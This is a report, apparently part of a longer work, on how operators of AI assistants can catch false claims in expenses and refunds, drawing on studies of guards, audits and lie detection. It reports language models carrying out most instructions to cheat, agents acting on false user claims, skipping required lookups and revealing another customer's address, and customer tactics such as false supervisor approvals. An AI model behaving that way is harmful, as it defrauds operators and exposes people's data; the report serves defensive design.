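An employee can also leave the adjusting to their own AI assistant by telling it to get the dinner approved and not asking how. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested how delegating a report affects people's honesty. Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported, so falsely reporting ten sixes paid 60 cents. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others left the reporting to a simple program.

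| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- |
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

More people cheated when they could state the lie less explicitly. A second experiment let participants choose whether to delegate, and the results among those who did were very similar. The last figure may exaggerate the effect, because the dial had seven settings and Köbis and colleagues counted everyone who did not choose full accuracy as cheating. A participant who chose the setting next to full accuracy may not have thought of it as lying.

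When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they did not clearly ask for more of it from machines than from people. Human and machine agents differed much more in how often they complied. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible in the die game and a second game, about tax, even though they earned more by complying. Four language models carried out about 95% of these instructions in the die game and 60% in the tax game, where cheating took money from the Red Cross.

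Those models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are long out of date. The most effective remedy was adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions. An employer can't add one when the employee runs the assistant at home.

These participants lied through a machine, but an employee who submits a false receipt to an AI assistant also lies to one. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* mentions an experiment by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a person. Dishonest people also preferred dealing with the machine. If that carries over to expenses, an operator that replaces its clerk with an assistant should expect more false claims. The same paper found that people behaved more prosocially when they delegated to artificial agents in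 a game about avoiding a shared loss, so delegation itself need not make people behave worse.

### Making further attempts less useful

The simplest defence is to accept one binding submission per dinner. The employee can correct the form as often as they like before sending it, but learns nothing about the decision until it is final. The loan officers could manipulate ratings efficiently because the software returned a result immediately for each new set of entries. The drawback is that an honest employee who mistypes a $204 dinner as $240 needs a person to reopen the case.

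A limit on retries is gentler and weaker. If a submission has a 20% chance of passing on each run, it passes within two attempts 36% of the time and within three 49% of the time. The limit has to apply to the dinner rather than the conversation or the account, because otherwise the employee can start a new chat or ask a colleague to submit the receipt. If a resubmission has the same restaurant, date and amount, the operator's software can return the earlier answer without running the model again. Repeating the same claim then can't produce a different answer, but honest employees can still correct real mistakes.

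Running the model several times and averaging the scores also reduces the role of luck. Jiang and colleagues show that, for their reviewers, the variance of an average falls in proportion to the number of independent scores. In the earlier example, averaging four runs halves the standard deviation, so the submission that averages 69 passes about 2% of the time instead of 16%. The chance that at least one of five attempts passes falls from 58% to 11%. Averaging does not help against a false submission that would deserve to pass if it were true, and one that averages 72 becomes even more likely to pass.

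Hiding the cutoff makes it harder to target, but users can still work it out from which submissions pass. An employee who knows only that the approval limit is between $0 and $1,000 can first submit a claim for $500, then keep halving the remaining range. After seven submissions, they will know the limit to within $8, although seven dinner claims in quick succession may attract attention.

The operator can instead vary the cutoff at random. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti cite earlier work showing that random rules reduce the advantage of manipulation. In the lending example, suppose the lender uses a cutoff of 70 or 80 with equal probability. Faking enough points to reach 70 now gives an applicant only a 50% chance of getting $1,000, so applicants below 65 stop faking. Total spending on faking among the 40 applicants falls from $5,500 to $3,000. But the lender still makes ten mistakes on average,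 accepting 2.5 unqualified applicants and refusing 7.5 qualified ones. It must also draw the cutoff only once for each applicant, or anyone refused at 80 can reapply and hope for 70.

The operator can also compare successive versions of a submission, which would have exposed the loan officer who kept changing the customer's debts. A change is most telling when it follows a refusal, alters a fact that should be fixed, and moves the submission just past the cutoff. The $540 dinner resubmitted at $490 meets all three conditions. Software can easily find such pairs if the operator keeps abandoned attempts, but a person should ask about them before drawing conclusions, because the restaurant may, for example, have taken a wrongly charged bottle of wine off the bill.

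None of these measures stops a user from testing a submission elsewhere. If an employer's assistant runs on a publicly available model, an applicant can try twenty versions of a CV on that model at home and submit the best one. The test is imperfect because the employer's instructions to its assistant may differ from the applicant's, but the employer will see only the final version and have no earlier ones to compare it with.

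### Secrecy and the honest user

Concealing the rules also harms people who have done nothing wrong. If a lender refuses an applicant without explanation, the applicant can't tell whether a clerk mistyped their income, whether to appeal, or what to improve before applying again. Hardt and colleagues note that transparency is highly desirable and that regulation sometimes requires it. They also doubt that secrecy works for long, because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions. They accept, however, that some classifiers may perform well only if they stay secret.

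Explaining a decision to honest users can also coach dishonest ones, depending on what the explanation says. A liar who is told "Claims over $500 need a manager's approval" learns what to type next time. "We need your bank to confirm the card payment of $240" is just as useful to an employee who really paid, but someone who invented the dinner can't meet that requirement by rewording the claim.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti go further and assume in their model that the operator announces how often it checks each kind of data and what happens to anyone it catches. Publishing this information helps deter people, because they can't take a risk into account if they don't know about it. The operator then needs to keep secret only which submissions it will check. But publishing the policy deters people only to the extent that the checks can catch them. An employee who took an old friend to dinner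 and reported it as business can read the policy and see that none of the checks would reveal the lie.

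## Checking claims against independent records

To catch the $240 dinner before paying for it, the operator needs information that did not come from the employee. A checking procedure for expenses could have six steps:

1. A model reads the receipt and the typed note and lists every claim separately: the restaurant charged $240, the employee paid it, the dinner was on Thursday, and a client was there.
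2. Software picks out the claims that the payment depends on, using a list that the operator wrote in advance for each type of expense.
3. For each of those claims, software fetches an independent record, such as card transactions that come directly from the employee's bank.
4. Software compares the claim with the record. Ordinary code can compare dates and amounts, but a restaurant may appear on card statements under its owner's name, so matching names can take a model or a person.
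5. Software labels the claim with a verification status: whether there has been a check, by what means, and with what result.
6. Ordinary code blocks the payment if any claim on the operator's list lacks the status it needs, whatever the model has concluded.

If the employee has allowed the bank to share card transactions, the invented dinner might come out like this:

| Claim | Independent record | Verification status |
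| --- | --- | --- |
| The employee was not on leave on Thursday | Leave system | Confirmed |
| The company has not already paid for this dinner | Earlier submissions and payments | Confirmed |
| The employee paid the restaurant $240 | Card transactions from the bank | No match found |
| A client was at the table | None, unless someone asks the client | Unchecked |

"No match found" is weaker evidence of a false claim than "contradicted", because the employee may have used a different card or the bank may not have processed the payment yet. The sensible response is to hold the reimbursement and ask for evidence of the payment, without accusing anyone.

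The client's presence is harder to confirm, because few companies want to phone a client to ask whether they came to dinner. If the code required confirmation of every claim, it would block nearly all honest client dinners. The operator therefore has to decide which claims to accept on the employee's word, and up to what amount. The labels show how much of each payment rests on the employee's word alone.

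The search for a record must also start from something the employee cannot choose, such as the account they logged in with. If they can type in a transaction number, they can enter the one for a colleague's dinner. A statement digitally signed by the bank can replace a direct feed, provided the bank account belongs to the employee.

The agent must not be able to write to the record either, because a user could then alter it just by asking. Hashemi Rad and colleagues gave one of their simulated customers this tactic. The customer asks the agent to add a small credit to the account's list of approved credits, and then to issue it.

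Agents sometimes skip lookups when an operator leaves the lookups to them. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) ran three models as an airline's agent. In tasks where the customer was entitled to a change, the models made between 15% and 34% of their changes after skipping a required lookup. The final booking could still be correct, so a test that checks only outcomes would miss the skipped lookups. In *STAGE* (2026), ordinary code runs the steps of the policy instead, giving the model one limited task at a time and validating the result before moving on.

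Hu found in *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) that summaries can drop the note that a claim is unverified, so the verification status belongs in a structured field attached to the claim.

### When a record contradicts the user

Fetching a record helps little if the model doesn't use it. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do, using 16 tasks in which a user asks for an action and gives a reason that a record can refute. In one task, the user asks the agent to void an invoice and says that nobody has paid any of it. The agent's search returns the invoice and the number of payments received, which is either zero or one.

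The researchers ran these tasks on 31 models that were not the newest available. When the user's claim was true, 27 of them acted in at least 80% of runs. The other four often declined to act on true claims, so their refusals would be weak evidence of how they handle false ones. The table gives averages for the 27, using the invoice as the example.

| What the user said about payments | What the record showed | Runs in which the agent acted |
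| --- | --- | --- |
| There were none | No payments | 95% |
| There were none | One payment | 28% |
| Nothing | No payments | 83% |
| Nothing | One payment | 67% |

The agents therefore acted on false claims in 28% of runs, with individual models ranging from 0% to 79%. The 67% is not an error rate in the same sense, because a user who doesn't mention payments hasn't lied and may have a good reason to void a partly paid invoice.

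The agents opened the record of an existing payment in 42% of runs when the user had denied that the payment existed, and in 13% when the user had said nothing, so the claim seems to have given them something to check. This looks like the opposite of Madiraju's result, in which models noticed fewer missing facts when the question stated them, but those models had nothing to compare the invented $3 with.

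The agents acted more than twice as often when the user said nothing about payments, so a dishonest user would have done better to keep quiet. Likewise, an employee whose dinner the company has already paid for may be more likely to get reimbursed by not mentioning the earlier payment than by denying it. The operator should therefore list the required claims in advance, so that software can look for an earlier payment whether or not the employee mentions it.

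Zhao and colleagues also tested three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra. The models acted in every run where the claim was true and in none where it was false. When the search gave only the number of attached records, the models opened the records in 86% to 100% of runs. With only 16 tasks, this doesn't show that they never make the mistake, but it is a large improvement on 28%.

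The older models did worse when the false claim concerned a record other than the one they had retrieved. In another set of tasks, a user asked the agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, and the search returned one reservation along with a count showing that two matched. The 18 models that reliably acted when only one reservation existed acted here in an average of 65% of runs, which rose to 78% when the user added that there was only one. GLM-4.7 changed most, from acting in 9% of runs without the claim, when it usually opened the second reservation, to 95% with the claim, when it rarely did.

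An employee who says "I haven't claimed for this before" is also making a claim about records other than the receipt. The three newest models were not misled in the reservation tasks, where they read both records every time and never acted. The two sets of tasks differ in several other ways, so the subject of the claim may not have caused the difference in results. Neither set covers claims about authority, such as "The finance director has already approved this."

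### What a better model can fix

These results support the hope that better models will solve the problem, at least where a record exists and the agent is allowed to read it. More reasoning by the same model can also help. Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b from low to high increased the share of runs in which it opened the second reservation from 8% to 95%, and reduced the share in which it acted from 95% to 3%.

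Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every model. Suppose the user's request and the agent's instructions are the same in two situations, but a claim behind the request is true in one and false in the other. If every lookup the agent is allowed to make gives the same results in both situations, or gives them with the same probabilities, then the agent is equally likely to act in both before it asks its first question.

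The proof proceeds one move at a time. The agent starts from identical text in both situations, so it is equally likely to make any particular lookup in either one. The lookup returns the same result in both, so the text is still identical when the agent chooses its next move, and so on until it acts or asks. The argument holds however intelligent the model is, and it applies to the two employees with identical receipts, one of whom never went to the dinner.

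Real evidence usually differs a little between true and false claims, and the limit has a form for that too:

|P(acts when true) − P(acts when false)| ≤ ε

Both are probabilities of acting before the first question. Here ε is the total-variation distance, the largest difference between the two situations in the probability of any set of things the agent might see.

Suppose the model can check only the employee's own work calendar, which shows an entry for 95% of genuine client dinners and 85% of invented ones, because most employees who invent a dinner also add it to their calendar. If nothing else distinguishes the submissions, ε is 0.10, so a model that approves 90% of the genuine dinners must approve at least 80% of the invented ones. Suppose the operator then adds card transactions, which match 98% of genuine dinners and also match 5% of invented ones, when the employee happened to pay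 for a private meal. A simple rule that approves only matching dinners would pass 98% of the genuine ones and 5% of the invented ones, which no model could do with the calendar alone.

If the available lookups can't distinguish a true claim from a false one, an extra instruction in the prompt, a gate in front of the payment tool or a second model will reduce the agent's chance of acting on either by the same amount. These checks can make the agent more cautious, but not better at telling which claims are true.

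The newest models showed this when the search returned only the first matching reservation, with no sign of others. They acted in 93% to 100% of runs when a second reservation existed, and in 96% to 100% when the search showed that there was only one. The researchers then added a note to the first result, warning that other reservations might also match. The models then acted in 3% to 14% of runs with two reservations and 4% to 13% with one. The note made them stop and ask about equally often whether or not a second reservation existed.

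The limit applies only until the agent asks its first question, because the answer may reveal which situation it is in. Zhao and colleagues propose that an agent may act if each claim behind the action meets one of three conditions: the agent has seen that the claim holds, the user has settled it when asked, or the agent has told the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. Asking works well when the agent needs to know which flight the user wants to cancel, because that is the user's decision. It doesn't work for "Did you pay the restaurant $240?", because an employee who invented the dinner will also say yes. Telling that employee about the doubt doesn't help either, though telling a manager might. Questioning a liar helps only if the agent asks for something the liar can't supply, such as confirmation from the bank.

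A lookup can hide information the agent needs. In a survey of 418 hand-picked lookup tools for agents, about two in five of those that limit how many results they return, excluding academic benchmarks, gave no sign that there were more. If such a tool returned only the latest ten payments to an employee, the agent could miss an earlier duplicate.

To see what harm this does, the researchers added a second customer with the same name and postcode to an existing test of a shop's agent. When the shop's lookup returned the wrong customer first, 13 older models changed that customer's records or used their payment method in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. They then tried a lookup that revealed neither account until the customer gave a street that matched one of them. This prevented the mix-ups, and the agents completed 66.5% of conversations,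 about the same as the 66.0% when there was only one such customer.

The simulated customer always gave their own street, though, and the researchers did not test one who lied. Anyone who knows where a customer lives could pass this check, so a real shop would still need a login. Another version of the lookup showed the agent both addresses with the house numbers partly hidden. In nearly two thirds of the conversations where the agent could reveal the other person's street name to the customer, it did. An impostor would need that name to pass the street check.

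### A receipt that adds up

An operator can check whether the figures on a receipt agree with each other before fetching any outside record. Suppose the employee did go to the restaurant but altered the receipt for a $120 dinner to claim $240. They could change only the total or double every figure.

| | Genuine receipt | Total changed | Every figure doubled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food | $80 | $80 | $160 |
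| Drinks | $20 | $20 | $40 |
| Tax, 10% | $10 | $10 | $20 |
| Service, 10% | $10 | $10 | $20 |
| Total | $120 | $240 | $240 |
| Card transaction | $120 | $120 | $120 |

If an employee changes only the total on a receipt, the items no longer add up to it, and a few lines of code will catch the error. If every amount is doubled, the items still add up and the tax is still 10%, so no calculation with the printed figures can reveal the change. Comparing the receipt with the card transaction reveals both kinds of change, because the employee can't alter the transaction.

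Engineers who run power grids have the same problem with meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, start from a standard linear model of a grid:

z = Hx + e

Here x is a list of unknown quantities describing the grid's state, z is a longer list of meter readings, H is a fixed table of numbers that relates the two, and e is measurement error. On the receipt, x would be the true prices of the food and the drinks, and z would be the five printed figures. Both entries in the row of H for the total would be 1.2, since the total is 1.2 times the food price plus 1.2 times the drinks price.

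The control centre calculates x̂, the estimate of x that best fits the readings. It then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the difference between the actual readings and those implied by the estimate. If the size of the residual exceeds a threshold, the software reports bad data. Engineers set the threshold so that ordinary meter errors push the residual above it only with a small, chosen probability. The genuine receipt has a residual of zero. If every figure counts equally, the receipt with only the total changed has a residual of about $62.

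Now suppose an attacker adds a list of false amounts, a, to the readings. If a = Hc, where c is any change to the underlying quantities, the estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + a) − H(x̂ + c) = (z − Hx̂) + (a − Hc) = z − Hx̂

This is the same as before, so the false readings will pass the test if the true ones would. The doubled receipt is an example, with c equal to $80 of food and $20 of drinks. The attacker has invented a different dinner and correctly worked out what its receipt would look like.

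In simulations of a grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that an attacker usually needed to control only 10 meters to shift one quantity by a particular amount. The attacker also has to know H, which is hard to find out for a real grid. For a receipt, the equivalent knowledge is how to add up and calculate 10%. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) shows that residual tests can also fail for more realistic, nonlinear models of a grid, and concludes that operators need other defences as well.

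The card transaction adds a sixth reading that the attacker can't alter. Liu and colleagues also analyse this case, because some meters have better physical protection than others. The attacker then needs a list of false amounts that equals Hc and is zero for every protected meter.

The employee can therefore no longer change the receipt's total, but can still move money between the items. They could list $100 of food and no drinks, and the sum, tax, service charge and card transaction would all agree. If the company's policy doesn't cover alcohol, it would still end up paying for $20 of wine. Only an itemised record from the restaurant would show the difference.

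Honest receipts don't always match card records exactly, because people leave tips and banks convert currencies. If the company ignores differences of up to $30, an employee can add $30 to every genuine dinner. A tighter limit leaves less room for this but sends more honest claims to a person for review. Even an imperfect record may deter lying. It seems to deter Danish taxpayers, who rarely understate income that a third party also reports.

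### Fixed code or a second model

The last step of the procedure requires a guard between the agent and its tools, and the guard must be able to block an action. Hashemi Rad and colleagues tried two guards in TACT-Bench, where simulated customers use false stories and pressure to try to get what a retailer's policy forbids. Both guards examine every proposed action that would change something, such as issuing a gift card. If a guard blocks the action, it sends the agent an explanation and a permitted next step.

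Tool-Guard is fixed code that compares the details of a proposed action with the retailer's database and the results of earlier lookups. If a gift card needs prior approval, code like this can check the account for a matching approval, and what the customer says about a supervisor won't affect the result. Tool-Guard cannot catch a violation that shows up only in the conversation.

Policy-Guard is a second copy of the model that runs the agent. It receives the policy, the whole conversation, the earlier lookups, the proposed action and a checklist for that type of action, and outputs PASS or BLOCK.

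The table shows averages over six models. The last row gives the researchers' combined score for refusing attacks and completing honest tasks.

| | No guard | Tool-Guard | Policy-Guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks that ended in failure | 39.3% | 30.9% | 29.9% |
| Honest tasks completed | 92.7% | 95.6% | 85.9% |
| Actions blocked in honest conversations, lowest to highest model | None | 0% to 5.9% | 18.4% to 38.3% |
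| Combined score | 54.7% | 63.3% | 56.8% |

Tool-Guard reduced the failure rate by 8.4 percentage points and Policy-Guard by 9.4, leaving it at about 30% with either. But agents completed about 10 percentage points fewer honest tasks with Policy-Guard than with Tool-Guard. Some of the actions Policy-Guard blocked in honest conversations did break a rule, but in 8.1% of honest conversations it never let an authorised action through.

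Weaker models improved most. GPT-OSS-120B's failure rate fell from 47% to 35% with Tool-Guard and to 33% with Policy-Guard, while Claude Opus 4.8's fell only from 28% to 27% with Tool-Guard and to 25% with Policy-Guard.

The remaining 30% still includes agents that refused the attack but withheld permitted help, which a guard that can only stop payments can't fix.

Kang and colleagues, who developed the original Policy-Guard, found a different ranking in an airline test. They ran each of 50 tasks four times and counted a task as successful only if the agent got it right every time.

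| Model | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

Here the fixed code made two of the three models worse, mainly by blocking changes that the policy allowed. The type of rule probably explains much of the difference. Of the airline's 43 requirements, 29 depend on the conversation or on earlier lookups, such as whether the customer agreed to the booking after seeing a full summary. The booking request can be identical whether the customer clearly agreed or never answered, so a guard that checks only the request must treat both cases alike. When the researchers hid the conversation from one version of their second model, all 104 attempts at tasks that required a change failed.

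The two fixed-code guards may also have differed. Kang and colleagues describe ToolGuard as having access only to the details of the proposed action, while the version in TACT-Bench also used the database and earlier lookups. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), the original ToolGuard can also use the conversation history.

A second model that reads the conversation is also exposed to the user's false claims. One version of PolicyGuard's prompt therefore tells the model to rely only on values confirmed by a lookup, not on what the user says. Kang and colleagues tested the guard on 24 airline tasks in which the agent should refuse, using GPT 5.4 for both the agent and the guard. Without false claims, the guarded agent handled all 24 tasks correctly in all four attempts. It handled 21 when the customer falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved the request, compared with 18 for the unguarded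 agent. When the customer falsely claimed that the airline had verified their identity, the guarded agent handled 23 and the unguarded agent 17. The guard helped, although it had no more information about the supervisor than the agent did.

Having a separate model make the decision seems to help in itself. When GPT 5.4 reviewed its own actions using the same policy and checklist, its success rate on the 50 airline tasks rose from 46% to only 50%, compared with 58% with the separate guard.

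For expenses, fixed code is the better choice for checking anything against a record, such as the amount, the date and whether the company has already paid. A second model suits rules about the conversation, such as whether the employee confirmed that the dinner was for business. The second model should be able to block a payment but not to mark a claim as confirmed, because its judgment may rest only on the employee's word.

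The operator also has to decide what happens when a guard's check ends in an error. In TACT-Bench, Policy-Guard allowed the action in these cases, which occurred 22 times with GPT-OSS-120B. A payment system should hold the money instead. This makes an honest employee wait a little longer for $240, but paying out after an error would give dishonest employees a reason to look for submissions that cause one.

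Both guards check an agent's actions but not its messages, so the agent can still write "your refund is approved" without calling any tool. The customer then has a written promise to show the operator. An operator can avoid this by having ordinary code send such messages, and only after the guard has allowed the payment.

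## Suspicion scores, random audits and penalties

If an employee takes an old friend to dinner and reports it as a client meal, the claim passes every check against a record, because only the business purpose is false. The operator can still estimate how likely such a claim is to be false, examine some claims more closely, and penalize anyone it catches lying.

### Signals and scores

A suspicion score estimates how likely a submission is to be false. It is based on signals, which are facts that are more common among false submissions than honest ones. Each signal can also have an innocent explanation.

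| Signal | Example | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording | Several customers describe a fault in the same sentences | They used the same AI assistant to write the complaint |
| Timing | An employee files a dinner on the last day the policy allows | They file everything at the end of the quarter |
| Amount | A $240 dinner from someone whose client meals average $130 | The client ordered the wine |
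| Image | A photograph of a cracked mug matches one from an earlier refund | The customer wrote to the shop twice about the same mug |
| Links | Six customer accounts share a delivery address | They live in a student residence |

Software can find reused images by shrinking each picture to a small grid and recording which squares are lighter than their neighbours. A resized or resaved copy gives nearly the same pattern, although its file hash would be completely different.

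Signals are simple to combine if they are independent. If 2% of submissions are false, the odds that a given one is false are 2 to 98. Each signal multiplies the odds by its frequency among false submissions divided by its frequency among honest ones. Suppose a reused image turns up in 20% of false refund requests and 0.1% of honest ones. A reused image then multiplies the odds by 200, which raises the chance that the request is false from 2% to about 80%. If 15% of false submissions and 10% of honest ones arrive late at night, a late arrival raises the chance only from 2% to 3%.

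Ten independent signals, each as weak as the late hour, would together raise it to 54%. But real signals overlap. An employee on a business trip may file late at night, from an unfamiliar device, in a foreign currency and for an unusual amount, and a score that multiplies the odds for each of these signals counts the same trip four times.

The dinner with the old friend may show no signal the first time. If the same guest appears on five submissions but has no part in the client's dealings with the company, the operator has reason to ask about the dinners.

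### Detecting lies from wording

Language models have so far been bad at judging whether a piece of writing is a lie. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) ran 12 experiments in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged whether people were lying. The experiments included more than 19,000 "AI participants", according to Michigan State University (2025), where Markowitz works. The model's best accuracy was 57.7%, on people's feelings about their friends.

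Models newer than Gemini 1.5 Flash did no better in a follow-up. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, on 700 statements, about half of them lies. The statements were hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating. In each run, the researchers instructed the models in one of seven theories of deception, and in half of the runs they added passages from that theory's literature. The models were right in 54.6% of 39,200 judgements, about as often as people typically are, and the passages made no difference to accuracy.

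Depending on the theory used, accuracy ranged only from 50.9% to 58.8%, but the share of statements the models judged truthful ranged from 32.2% to 88.1%. An operator that tells its assistant to be suspicious may therefore get many more flags without the flags being more accurate.

Classifiers trained specifically on true and false statements do better. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 years of this research and pooled results from 3,653 models. Average accuracy was 74.4% on tests with equal numbers of lies and truths. More complex methods barely improved accuracy, and language models that were only prompted scored about a percentage point lower than simple statistical models.

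Accuracy in an expenses office would probably be lower than even 74.4%. Researchers tested fewer than a quarter of the models in the full review on data from a separate source, which lowered accuracy by almost 5 points on average. Some earlier classifiers did no better than chance on another topic. In the most reused dataset, the genuine hotel reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers, so a classifier could score well by telling the two sources apart. Only about one report in eight used statements whose truth the researchers could verify. Loconte and colleagues searched for studies in early 2025, so their review misses the newest models.

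Liars can also evade detection by having a language model reword their statements. When Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* on lies that a trained classifier had caught, about nine in ten of the reworded lies got past it.

An honest employee would also write "dinner with client, four people", so the wording doesn't show whether the entry is false. According to Levine's truth-default theory, the best ways to detect a lie are evidence and confessions, and the models had neither in these tests.

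Another of the seven theories, the verifiability approach, is more useful to an operator. It holds that honest people tend to volunteer details that someone could check, while liars avoid them. This is a weak test of truth, about 60% accurate by Loconte and colleagues' conversion. But an operator can ask every employee for the client's full name and what they discussed, then check the facts with a few of the clients instead of judging the prose.

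### What happens to 10,000 submissions

Suppose a company receives 10,000 expense submissions, of which 2% are false. Its detector catches 90% of the false ones and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones, far better than the average classifier in the research on wording.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Honest | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

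Of the 670 flagged submissions, 490 are honest, or 73%. The detector catches nearly every liar, and most of the people it flags have done nothing wrong, because honest submissions outnumber false ones by 49 to 1. If b is the base rate (the share of all submissions that are false), t the share of false submissions that the detector flags and f the share of honest ones it flags, the share of flags that are correct is

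bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

The share of flagged submissions that are honest depends heavily on b, the base rate of false submissions. With the same detector, 33% of flagged submissions would be honest if one in ten submissions were false, and 92% if one in 200 were. For at least half of the flags to be correct at a base rate of 2%, the detector could wrongly flag no more than 1.8% of honest submissions.

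A text classifier that was right 74.4% of the time on both lies and truths would flag about 2,660 of the 10,000 submissions, and 94% of those flagged would be honest. The classifiers in the review adjusted somewhat when one class was much larger, but not enough. Where 90% of statements belonged to the larger class, their average accuracy was 83.6%, while always guessing that class would have scored 90%. Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge these systems, though, because approving every submission would be right 98% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the company's detector.

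Whether 490 false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after a flag. If the company automatically refuses every flagged claim, it saves $43,200 on 180 invented dinners at $240 each, but withholds $117,600 from honest employees for 490 real dinners at the same price. If a person spends 15 minutes checking each flagged claim instead, the reviews take about 168 staff hours, and most honest employees just wait a day or two longer. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) makes the same distinction for social benefits. It mentions the worry that AI could cut off thousands of eligible people on suspicion of fraud, and suggests using AI to choose a limited number of applicants for human audits instead.

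The reviewer can undo some of the benefit. People tend to believe statements whether or not they are true, and *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that they wrongly dismiss an AI system's accusations even when the system is confident. Loconte and colleagues cite research in which human involvement lowered the accuracy of a good detector, and a study in which people relied too much on an algorithm's advice. In the expenses office, a reviewer who doubted every flag would be right 73% of the time but would let all 180 liars through. It is better to give the reviewer the reason for the flag, such as an earlier refund with a matching photograph, because they can check it.

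### Who bears the false alarms

At a 5% false-flag rate, an employee who files three honest submissions a month has an 84% chance of at least one false flag in a year, if the errors fall at random. But the same people will probably be flagged repeatedly, because a nurse on night shifts will keep filing at 3 a.m. and two colleagues who share a flat will keep sharing an address.

A detector's average false-alarm rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose a tenth of the honest submissions come from staff who write in a second language, and the detector wrongly flags 15% of those and 3.9% of the rest. The overall rate is 5%, but the second-language writers receive 30% of the false alarms.

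Those figures are invented, and research on lie detection gives only indirect reasons to expect something like them. Of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed, 82% used English-language data, and the review cites a finding that some signs of lying carry over between topics but not between languages. Errors are therefore more likely for people whose writing differs from the training data, but it is unclear from this whether they would be flagged too often or too rarely. Research on enforcement is more direct. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti cite work on harm from errors in automated benefit systems and on differences in audit risk between groups. An operator can measure the problem in its own system by auditing a random sample and comparing how often the system had flagged the honest people in each group.

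### When lying pays

A flag matters to a liar only if it leads to a loss. Suppose a successful lie gains g, the operator catches it with probability q, and the liar then gets nothing and pays a penalty F. On average, the lie earns

(1 − q)g − qF

A lie makes money on average when q, the chance of getting caught, is below g/(g + F), where g is the gain from the lie and F is the penalty. For the $240 dinner and a penalty of $960, the threshold is 240/1,200, or 20%. The lie earns $60 on average with a 15% chance of getting caught, and loses $60 with a 25% chance.

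The chance that the operator catches a lie is the audit rate multiplied by the chance that the auditor recognises the lie in an audited submission, so the audit rate can be much higher than q.

| Share of lies that an audit recognises | Share of submissions to audit for a 20% chance of catching a lie |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 20% | 100% |
| 10% | Impossible |

If auditors recognise only one forgery in ten, an employee whose every submission is audited still earns an average of $120 per invented dinner. That rate is plausible, since the three loan reviewers identified a real fault in a forged file about as often. The company could raise the penalty to $2,160, so that a 10% chance of being caught would be enough to cancel the average gain. It could also keep the original penalty and give auditors better evidence, such as card transactions. If this let them recognise 80%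 of invented dinners, auditing a quarter of submissions would be enough.

The penalty, F, differs greatly between users. An employee who could lose a job worth $10,000 more to them than the next best one has a threshold of only 2.3%. A customer who risks only a refused refund has an F of zero, so lying is profitable unless the shop is certain to catch it. Closing an account that the customer values at $60 lowers the threshold to 80%, but most checks fall far short of that detection rate when the customer says that a coat felt cheaper than it looked.

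Liars can also choose what to claim. Das and colleagues give the example of a US benefit for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets, where the agency can audit only some applicants and must decide which reported amounts to audit most often. In their model, each liar picks the report with the highest average gain, given how often each report is audited. If a company audits 20% of all meals and its audits always detect a lie, an invented $240 dinner breaks even, but an invented $490 dinner earns $200 on average. To eliminate the average gain from both, the company would have to audit 20% of $240 dinners and 34% of $490 dinners. For $100 meals, auditing 9.4% would be enough.

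Everything so far assumes that people lie whenever they gain from it on average. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*, tested this in a company by varying how closely it monitored its staff. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* describes the participants as 768 telemarketing employees who phoned people to ask for donations. A significant fraction behaved roughly as the assumption predicts, but a substantial proportion did not respond to the changes in monitoring at all. The difference was related to how employees felt the employer generally treated them.

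Wrongly accusing honest employees could therefore do harm that the formula leaves out, if it leads people who had never thought about cheating to consider it. The experiment doesn't prove this, since employees with different attitudes may have differed in other ways too.

People who do weigh the risk of being caught also differ in how much they have to lose. An employee who plans to resign next month cares less about dismissal than one with a mortgage and ten years of service. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that the best uniform audit rate for such a mixed group deters only some of its members, so a company that still finds claims for invented dinners may already be auditing enough.

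### How severe the penalty should be

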